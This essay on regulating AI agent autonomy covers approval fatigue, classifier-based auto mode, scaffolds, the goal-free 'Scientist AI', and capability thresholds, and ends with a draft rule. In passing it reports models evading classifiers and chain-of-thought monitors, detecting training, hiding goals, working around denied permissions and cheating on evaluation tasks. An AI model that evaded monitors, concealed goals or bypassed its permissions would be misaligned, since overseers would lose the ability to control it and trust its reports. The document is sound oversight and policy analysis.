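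- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Others first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and although they saw fewer requests, they let through about 60%.

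- In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't help: the share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who had not. These are self-reports from a sample that was not representative.

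- Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change. But approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

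Part of the problem is that an approval request typically shows a command and not its effect, so a user who approves one short command may be authorising everything in a long script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not give the user enough information.

People pay attention to requests they can understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans over taste, but they evidently read them. A limit should therefore require approval for the plan and for the few actions that nobody can undo, with a description of what each would change. Anthropic advises against laws that require approval for every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone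 safer. The company would profit if such laws were not passed, but the evidence supports its advice.

### The commercial pull towards fewer interruptions

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. A separate program called a classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. At companies that adopted this "auto mode", its users submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because keen users adopted it first. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with all permission checks bypassed, and the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode to stop its engineers from bypassing them.

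The change may well reduce accidents. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Also requiring human approval would have stopped only 6 more commands out of 1,053. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, though the users who chose each mode may have differed in other ways.

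However, a limit on autonomy is meant to make a human decide, and auto mode removes that decision. This matters more if the danger is a model that works against its users than if it is a model that makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to get past it. After improvements, the classifier missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real work. But if a hostile model faced that rate on three independent attempts, it would have about a 20% chance of getting at least one through. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

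A company that required human approval while its rivals did not would probably lose customers, so a regulator who wants such a rule has to apply it to every developer at once. Developers could fairly object if the rule required hundreds of approvals that make no one safer, which is another reason to reserve human approval for a few important decisions.

### Long tasks in approved pieces

A user who wants a harmful result can divide a long task into short ones and approve each piece. The payroll agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and with a slope of 0.6 it would succeed at a 40-hour task about 20% of the time and at a one-hour task about 86% of the time. If the user could divide the 40-hour task into 40 one-hour pieces, check each result and repeat the failures, the whole task would take about 47 attempts on average.

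That calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in practice the agent would keep failing at some pieces, and the user would have to do those or find another way. Some tasks also don't divide neatly, because the right next step depends on understanding all the work so far. But a person who plans the work and catches errors can often achieve more with an agent than it could alone. Limiting autonomy therefore does not limit what people can do with the model, and may encourage them to use it more effectively.

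Dividing the work into pieces is much less of a problem when the user is honest and the worry is loss of control. A user who understands the whole job has many chances to notice that something is wrong. This protection fails if each piece looks harmless and nobody checks how the pieces fit together, so someone should review the combined result before it takes effect.

### Who can remove the restriction

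All these restrictions are part of a model's deployment, so whoever controls the deployment can remove them. A Claude Code user can change the approval mode with a keyboard shortcut, although a company's administrator can set the default for all staff and switch auto mode off. Someone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can write a scaffold that never pauses for human input, and the copy would include only the restrictions built in by training.

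Customers can change the scaffold even without the weights. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used an intermediary service to run Fable in OpenAI's software and Astra in Anthropic's. This was ordinary research, but it shows that a developer that keeps a model on its own servers may still not control the scaffold.

A rule that covered only products on sale would leave out the developer's own agents, which may include its most capable unreleased models. The developer always has the weights, and at Anthropic, auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code. If the danger lies in AI systems that do research on AI, the autonomy of these internal agents matters most.

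### Hosting, logs, liability and certificates

Hosted access is the best way to stop customers from removing restrictions, provided the developer hosts the scaffold as well as the model. Customers then can't delete the approval step or add a forbidden tool. This would be a heavy burden on the many companies that build their own products on top of a model and need to write their own scaffolds. If they use the model through an API instead, the developer sees only separate requests. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably tell whether a hundred requests come from one unattended run or from many supervised ones. A law could require customers to label their sessions, but a dishonest customer would label them falsely. For models with the most dangerous skills, a regulator should allow access only through a scaffold that the developer hosts.

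Logging would help investigators find out who removed a restriction, but in a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers log or audit their agents' actions. Logs could also prevent some harm if somebody reads them in time. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the runs, but they suggest that a separate monitor reading the log during the run could stop many failures that a human would otherwise discover the next day.

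Liability would give companies a financial reason to leave restrictions in place. The law should hold the company that chose the agent's permissions and approval settings responsible, rather than the person who clicked "yes". If that person is liable, the company can protect itself by showing more approval requests, which people will then read even less carefully. Liability would have little effect on criminals, or on a company that could cause harm far greater than its assets could cover.

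Certification can make the restrictions easier to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) already documents 30 widely used agents under headings that include autonomy and control, so outsiders can compare them. With autonomy certificates, a hosting service could also refuse to run an agent outside its certified conditions.

But if an agent's certificate depends on human approval, the certifier also has to test the people who give that approval. It could insert fake dangerous requests into ordinary sessions, as Anthropic did, and measure how often the customer's staff refuse them. If the staff refuse only 14%, the certifier should require narrower permissions or an automatic check before it treats the agent as supervised.

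## Training skilled models that do not act on their own

Permissions, caps and approval requests do not change the model itself, so whoever controls the deployment can remove them. A developer could instead try to train a highly skilled model that has no goals of its own to act on. If this worked, every copy of the model would have the same restriction. Three proposals aim at something like this, and each limits a different quantity.

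### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but does not try to influence them. The paper traces dangerous agency to three properties: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). It argues that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, with few affordances and no goals.

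It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right, averaging over the theories. The payroll company might ask whether moving the salary records on Tuesday will corrupt any of them, and the machine might estimate a 4% probability that the answer is "yes".

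Several features of the design should keep the model from developing goals. The model learns from a fixed set of data, so training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Each question has only one correct probability, so the model cannot choose an answer for its effect on events. The model treats "someone wrote X" as an observation to explain, and the truth of X as one possible cause, so it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' views. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

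Bengio and colleagues add that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer, and that ten extra bits of length make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data is seen. This penalty protects less than it seems to, because it is cancelled if the longer theory predicts the entire dataset ten bits better, which is a tiny improvement per observation in a dataset of a million. Their case therefore depends mostly on their other argument, that a hidden agenda would make the predictions worse.

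This design mainly limits goal-directedness, which has no unit of measurement. An inspector could check that the model gives identical answers to identical questions, as it should if it has no memory, but a model with a goal and no memory would also pass that test. Training records are better evidence, because an inspector can use them to check whether the consequences of an answer ever affected training.

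### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* names a different set of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre would prohibit building systems that combine high levels of all three until people can guarantee that they are secure. He calls the controllable alternatives "Tool AI", and regards systems that are autonomous but narrow as among the least problematic.

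To enforce the rule in *Keep the Future Human*, a regulator would need thresholds for intelligence, generality and autonomy. Suppose intelligence counts as high at a 50% horizon of 40 hours, generality if the model reaches that horizon in ten kinds of work, and autonomy from L4 on the scale that grades agents by the user's role. A model with a 60-hour horizon in twelve kinds of work would then be legal while its users ran it at L3. But users can raise the same model to L4, where it would be forbidden.

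To prevent this, the regulator should grade a model by the highest autonomy level that a user could easily give it. Nearly every general-purpose model would then count as highly autonomous, so in practice the rule would limit only generality and intelligence. The rule would allow a model that is both general and highly intelligent only if someone could train it to stay a tool.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

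In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward. If people may at some point withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it. They argue that other systems that plan far ahead have the same incentive.

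Their phrase "a long time horizon" refers to the planning horizon, not METR's measure. An agent that can do a month's work could still fall outside the ban if it optimised only for its current task.

Cohen and colleagues do not expect testing to reveal a breach, so they rely on mandatory reporting and controls on production. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers cannot easily find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so.

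Inspectors could at least read in the training code how far ahead an agent was trained to look. In reinforcement learning, developers often multiply a reward by a number slightly below one for each step of delay. If that number is 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. If it is 0.999, a reward 693 steps away counts half as much. Without such a discount, the length of a training run determines how far ahead the agent is trained to look. An agent might still learn goals that extend further into the future than its rewards did, and inspectors could not tell this from the training code.

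### How fewer mistakes make longer tasks possible

The main objection to all these proposals is that skill at long tasks may bring autonomy with it. Long tasks require planning, recovering from errors and keeping track of what has happened, and a system needs the same abilities to act alone. Training for longer tasks would then increase both skill and autonomy. The strength of this objection depends on why models become able to complete longer tasks, and one possible reason is that they make fewer mistakes.

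Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for this. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

This is the constant hazard that Ord assumed, counted in steps instead of minutes.

| Accuracy per step | Steps that half of runs survive |
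|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can complete ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. At these accuracies, halving the error rate doubles the length. A developer might therefore exceed a limit on time horizon by training only on short tasks.

Repairing mistakes works just as well as avoiding them. If a model errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps ruin the task, and half of runs again last 693 steps. The objection is weak when a model achieves this through accuracy, since being right more often at each step doesn't give a system anything to pursue. It is stronger when the model relies on recovery, because recovering from an error means returning to a target.

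Real models do not have constant accuracy. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that did equally well on the first step.

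The models' mistakes also led to more mistakes. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in very large models. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

In another test, models had to add up many words in a single answer, with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the error rate was the same at every step, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude one in 1,940. A person who needed ten seconds per step would take six hours to do GPT-5's sum. GPT-5 took no action in the world to do it, so a model can do at least one kind of long task without autonomy. But the researchers had supplied the plan, and nothing unexpected happened. They call success at their task necessary but not sufficient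 for long tasks in the real world.

### Whether long tasks require something like wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares argues that being able to complete long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same property. He uses "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, where a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it despite any obstacles. Surprises constantly disrupt plans in the real world, so a system can reliably complete long tasks only if it keeps pursuing the outcome after each one, and it will then look as if it wants to complete them. Soares adds that the system may be steering towards something its developers never intended, and that an attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle.

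Today's agents already behave a little like this. When a user denies a coding agent permission, the agent often looks for another way to do the job.

Paul Christiano, replying to the post, accuses Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest ways around obstacles to X, but the user can make it work towards Y by changing the request. The usual arguments about AI risk, he says, depend on a kind of wanting that people cannot control or test for. Christiano does expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, especially reward. He attributes this to training that gives them high reward in many situations, and sees no compelling argument that task length is responsible.

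Christiano's distinction is more useful for writing a limit. Time horizons have grown greatly since GPT-4, yet users still redirect agents by typing a new request. This is evidence against a close link between the ability to do long tasks and having fixed goals. But agents could still have goals that they conceal.

If Christiano is right, regulators should look at what the training rewards. Another commenter suggests that a developer could train an AI for six-month projects by having people rate each hour of its work on how well it seemed to serve the project, without rewarding the final result. The AI would then have less incentive to pursue that result, but it might also perform worse because raters would fail to recognize some good moves.

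Developers have their own reasons to score smaller pieces of work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly score individual steps. But if a step is scored by its estimated chance of leading to final success, the training still rewards the distant result.

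There is little direct evidence on how reinforcement learning affects a model's goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals, and that later training, including reinforcement learning, typically gives it some. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why their reasoning models ignored earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at a task rather than continue a text, which would support the objection, or the models may not have looked back at their earlier answers. Models without this training also improved when the researchers hid the earlier turns from them, so at least some of the benefit is available without training a model to pursue goals.

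A better test would start with two copies of one model. A developer would reward the first for finishing long tasks and train the second on hour-by-hour ratings, until both had the same time horizon. Evaluators would then interrupt both, deny them permissions and tell them to stop. If Soares is right, the copies should resist about equally.

### The predictor in a loop

Even a predictor without goals can be used to run an agent. The payroll company could write a short program that queries the predictor for the command a skilled engineer would most probably run next, runs it, adds the result to the next query and repeats. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe this method and warn that someone might build such an agent inadvertently. The program supplies the goal, memory and affordances that the predictor lacks. This scaffold may also lengthen the time horizon, since Chen and colleagues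 report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold.

A model without goals can therefore end up at any autonomy level, so training alone cannot enforce a limit on autonomy. But the loop doesn't bring back every danger, because its goal is a line of text that an inspector can read and a user can change, whereas reward training might produce a goal that nobody wrote down. Bengio and colleagues concede that plans made with the loop could still include harmful intermediate aims, such as gaining power, because these help with almost any goal.

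Their main technical reply is a guardrail in which a second copy of the Scientist AI estimates the probability that an answer or action will cause harm, and blocks it if that probability is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the payroll job takes 300 commands. If each command had an independent 0.9% chance of causing harm, the guardrail would allow all of them, but the chance of harm somewhere in the job would be 93%. Keeping the total to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.003% per command, and the second copy would have to estimate probabilities that small accurately. Longer tasks would need an even lower threshold, so the guardrail should also judge the plan as a whole.

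Someone with the model's weights could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot prevent misuse, and they also call for regulation and treaties.

### What exists so far

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, is developing the Scientist AI. In July 2026 it released a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The central requirement is "consequence invariance", meaning that training never gives the predictor feedback on the consequences of its answers. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper argues that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers. The training does not encourage such dishonesty, and it penalises the inaccuracy involved.

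Inspectors could not confirm this from the predictor's overall accuracy alone. If a hundred important answers out of a million were deceptive, its average error would rise by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. The safety case therefore depends on its assumptions about training. LawZero proposes experiments to test them but does not yet report results. It also says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor, although it is currently researching such agents.

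In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Scientist AI. Scale is one of the obstacles. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had tried the methods for weighing theories only in particular domains, with theories short enough for a small network to generate.

LawZero has published an experiment in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had masked parts of their internal activity or added noise to it, and could learn to distinguish the two. Developers have used such masking during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This matters for any safety case that rests on training, because a model that can distinguish training from use could behave differently in each.

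If a developer produces a Scientist AI, evaluators should measure its time horizon inside the best agent loop they can build, since a determined user would run it that way.

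## Writing the limit: thresholds already tried and a worked draft

Companies and legislators have already written thresholds for task length, autonomy or the speed of AI research. Nearly all are triggers, which require a developer to do something once a model crosses them, rather than ceilings, which forbid crossing them. A developer that meets a trigger's requirements can keep building stronger models, so a trigger protects people only as well as the safeguards it requires.

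### Thresholds in hours

In October 2024, Anthropic added a checkpoint to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model would reach the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The checkpoint replaced an older threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without help. That threshold had automatically required stricter safety standards, while the checkpoint called only for further evaluation and faster work on safeguards.

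The checkpoint did not specify a success rate, so whether a model had reached it depended on the rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had reached it judged by its 50% horizon of nearly five hours, but was far below it judged by its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Useful tests of this kind were also running out. *wunan's shortform* quotes a thread saying that an Anthropic system card described all the company's tests of AI research skill as close to saturation.

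METR's 2025 reports on the GPT-5 series set the level of concern much higher, at a 50% horizon of about 40 hours or an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. METR used these figures to judge whether a low score was enough to rule out catastrophic risk. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR completed before the model's release. That model's horizon was only about a fifteenth of the level of concern, so it was easy to argue that the low score ruled out catastrophic risk.

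GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is at that level, though METR measured it on a newer suite. By then OpenAI had been selling the model for 11 weeks. Once the model reached the threshold, METR could no longer argue that its risk was low because its horizon was short. Reaching the threshold didn't stop anything, because METR advises companies and has no power over them.

### Autonomy in European law

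Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria by which the European Commission can decide that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The criterion on capabilities includes the model's "level of autonomy", along with its adaptability and the tools it has access to, but the annex gives no scale or threshold for autonomy. The Act relies mainly on training computation instead, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

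The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but may still sell it. The Commission's power to ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model comes closest to a real stop. But that power does not depend on the model's autonomy level, and a developer cannot work out in advance how much autonomy would be too much.

### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

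OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A system at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Long-range autonomy is only a "research category", which covers possible dangers that do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. One of those criteria is that the risk can be measured.

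Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches High self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model released by OpenAI to reach this level. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI had the model find the causes of failed research experiments, write faster programs for OpenAI's chips, speed up the training of a small language model and improve an already trained one. Mowshowitz thinks the tests give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally.

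OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment for internal training and tests, and released the model. The threshold worked as written, but in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. This should worry anyone who relies on triggers, because the safeguards may be getting weaker just as the threshold makes them necessary. Mowshowitz doubts that they would be enough when they mattered most.

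### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's present threshold measures the effect of AI on the company's research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that Anthropic observes or expects two years of progress at the baseline rate in a single year. For the doubling to count, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

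Anthropic invited METR to study the pace of its AI R&D. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November after 11 weeks of work at the company. METR had access to internal data and scores for unreleased models, and conducted about fifteen interviews with staff. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that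 AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If that share applies to the index, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without AI's contribution the index would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The index cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed a line at 2. If the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was at least 2 is about 37% for a curve centred on 1.9, and 56% for one centred on the middle of the interval. The choice of baseline adds more doubt. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do. If an index appears to speed up from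 7 points a year to 14, but the true earlier pace was 10, the pace has risen 1.4 times rather than doubled.

Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, according to 80,000 Hours, by treating Claude Mythos as a single jump from an unusually large training run. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers that the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its evidence that Anthropic did not redact. METR had sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't weigh the evidence that was removed. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show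 other developers how to go faster.

This is a decent reason to keep them from the public, but not from a regulator. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. In the private version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company called it plausible that it was exceeding 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

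Anthropic itself settled the question on 10 November, when it stated in an amended filing for its stock-market launch that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this, and deciding based on expectations makes sense when measurements arrive late. But Anthropic didn't say in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

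Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, improve its security and assess its models' alignment more systematically. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". As of the filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision. It had released two new models the day before, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

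The same article puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. A company with commitments this large can hardly stop on its own, and it has a strong reason to interpret its own thresholds leniently. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring that this threshold had been met shortly before selling shares.

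| Threshold | What crossing it requires | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2–8 hour checkpoint | More evaluation, faster work on safeguards | Models reached the range at 50% success, and Anthropic now uses a different measure |
| METR's level of concern, about 40 hours at 50% | Other evidence before METR calls the risk low | GPT-6 Astra reached it after release |
| Autonomy in Annex XIII | Safety duties, if the Commission designates the model | No level exists to cross |
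| OpenAI's High self-improvement | Safeguards before release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with added safeguards |
| Anthropic's two years in one | Security, monitoring and alignment work | Anthropic declared it met and continued |

### What a measure of pace catches

A time horizon measures one agent, but a company's pace depends on how many agents it runs and how people use them. If an agent has a research horizon of six hours, a company running 30,000 copies can try far more ideas than one running ten, even though the horizon is six hours in both cases. Anthropic's staff told METR in interviews that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than from AI working on its own, and one researcher credited promising new directions to people giving Claude ten ideas at once. These interviews suggest that a limit on task length or autonomy would miss much of the speed-up.

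A measure of pace also includes unreleased models if the developer shares its data. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released.

But pace is slow to measure. METR needed a year of scores to estimate a change that began in October 2025, and Anthropic admits in its filing that it has recognised such accelerations only afterwards. Quicker indicators, such as informal staff polls, are poor. Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately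 support its claim that the risk was very low.

A limit on pace also leaves capability uncapped. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest horizon grows from 40 hours to 640 in a little over 14 months. At half that pace, the same growth takes nearly 29 months, and horizons keep growing afterwards. Pace also gives a regulator no information about a hacker who rents one dangerous model. It is therefore best used as a trigger for closer inspection, alongside a ceiling on horizons for dangerous kinds of work.

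### A specimen rule

The draft below combines the two. Its numbers assume that serious harm becomes likely once an agent's time horizon reaches 60 hours for network attacks or 120 hours for AI research. Nobody has established those figures, and a legislator would have to get actual ones from tests on the dangerous tasks themselves.

1. No developer may continue to train, use or release a model that is over a limit. The limits are 20 hours for network attacks and 40 hours for AI research.
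2. Evaluators use a named edition of a private task suite, with at least 60 tasks in each field and some as long as four times the limit. Skilled people must have completed and timed at least half of the tasks longer than eight hours.
3. Evaluators run each task six times and calculate the 50% horizon with a fixed formula. For network attacks, a task counts as solved if any of the six runs succeeds.
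4. On each attempt, the agent may spend as much as the human work would cost at $150 an hour. If its horizon is still rising at that budget, evaluators double the budget and test again.
5. A model is over a limit if the top of its 95% interval is above the limit. Until evaluators have repaired a task on which the agent cheated, they score it in whichever way gives the longer horizon.
6. Evaluators test a model before its developer first uses it, every six weeks while training continues, and after any major change to its tools.
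7. If the top of the interval is above half of either limit, the developer may run the model only in a scaffold that waits for a human before the agent changes another model's training or tests, obtains credentials or copies model weights.
8. If a model's overall software horizon passes 160 hours, or its developer's pace reaches twice the baseline, evaluators test it on further kinds of dangerous work and repeat the main tests every three weeks.
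9. Developers give evaluators their unreleased models and unredacted data. They may keep technical details out of the public report, but not the horizon, the interval or the verdict.

The separate limits allow a model to excel at repairing software or doing accounts. The suite is private so that models can't have memorised the answers, and it has a named edition so that a revision can't change a verdict. The longest tasks are well above the limit so that the suite includes tasks that an agent close to the limit can fail.

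The rule uses the 50% horizon because the choice of formula affects an 80% horizon more. For attack tasks, one success in six runs counts as a success, since attackers can retry. AI research tasks are scored the ordinary way because each attempt may require an expensive experiment, although that reason weakens as computing gets cheaper.

The margin combines a factor of 2.3 for consistent error in the human times with a factor of 1.3 for growth in the six weeks between tests, at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Together they make a factor of 3, which lowers the danger levels of 60 and 120 hours to limits of 20 and 40 hours. The upper-bound rule covers only sampling error, so it doesn't overlap with the margin. If the regulator found the danger levels by testing earlier models on the same suite, the timing error would affect the danger levels and the limits equally. The regulator could then drop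 the factor of 2.3, which would raise the limits to 46 and 92 hours.

Growth between tests also explains the trigger on pace. If horizons began to double every 1.8 months, they would grow by a factor of 1.7 in six weeks, which exceeds the margin. Testing every three weeks would bring the growth between tests back to a factor of 1.3.

Thorough tests are affordable. If the attack tasks average 20 hours and the research tasks 40, running 60 of each six times costs at most $3.2 million at the first budget. Anthropic takes in that much in under 40 minutes, based on the $33.2 billion in revenue that Observer reported for the first nine months of 2026. Timing people on the long tasks costs more, but the regulator pays for it once per edition.

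Meeting the autonomy condition never exempts a model from a limit, because anyone who obtains the weights can remove the approval step. The condition applies in the band below the limit, where the main worries are accidents and a model that secretly works against its developer. The listed actions are based on the dangers in OpenAI's system card, which describes agents that corrupt later research or obtain credentials and model weights. The condition also covers the developer's own agents, because they work on the next model.

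### Three models under the rule

Three invented models show how the rule works. Their first tests are as imprecise as METR's test of Mythos Preview, so each interval runs from the central estimate divided by 2.54 to the central estimate multiplied by 2.54.

| Model | Software overall | Network attacks (limit 20) | AI research (limit 40) | First verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 hours (4 to 25) | 3 hours (1 to 8) | 6 hours (2 to 15) | Permitted |
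| Birch | 30 hours (12 to 76) | 5 hours (2 to 13) | 24 hours (9 to 61) | Forbidden |
| Cedar | 30 hours (12 to 76) | 60 hours (24 to 152) | 7 hours (3 to 18) | Forbidden |

Alder is easy. The tops of its intervals are below even half the limits, so its users may run it unattended.

Birch's interval for AI research includes the 40-hour limit, so its developer may not use it yet, although the chance that its true horizon is over the limit is only 14%. The developer pays for four times as many research tasks. If the central estimate stays at 24 hours, the interval narrows to 15 to 38 hours, the chance of being over the limit falls to under 2%, and the developer may legally use Birch. The autonomy condition applies because 38 hours is still more than half the limit.

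Cedar's developer trained it for security work. It has the same overall software horizon as Birch, so a single limit on software would give the same result for both. But Cedar's entire interval for network attacks is above 20 hours, which makes it illegal under any reasonable decision rule. Better tests or supervision won't change that. The developer can either remove some of the skill and resubmit the model, or abandon it.

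### Where the rule goes wrong

The verdict on Cedar may be a mistake. A model that finds weaknesses in networks is very useful to their defenders, and companies already offer such models to selected customers. Anthropic, for example, limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations working in cybersecurity and biomedicine. The rule could exempt models that run only on the developer's servers for licensed defenders. That would turn the ceiling back into a trigger for safeguards, and thieves or dishonest customers might still gain access to them. An exemption is defensible if attackers already have something as good as Cedar, but otherwise the ban protects more people than the model would.

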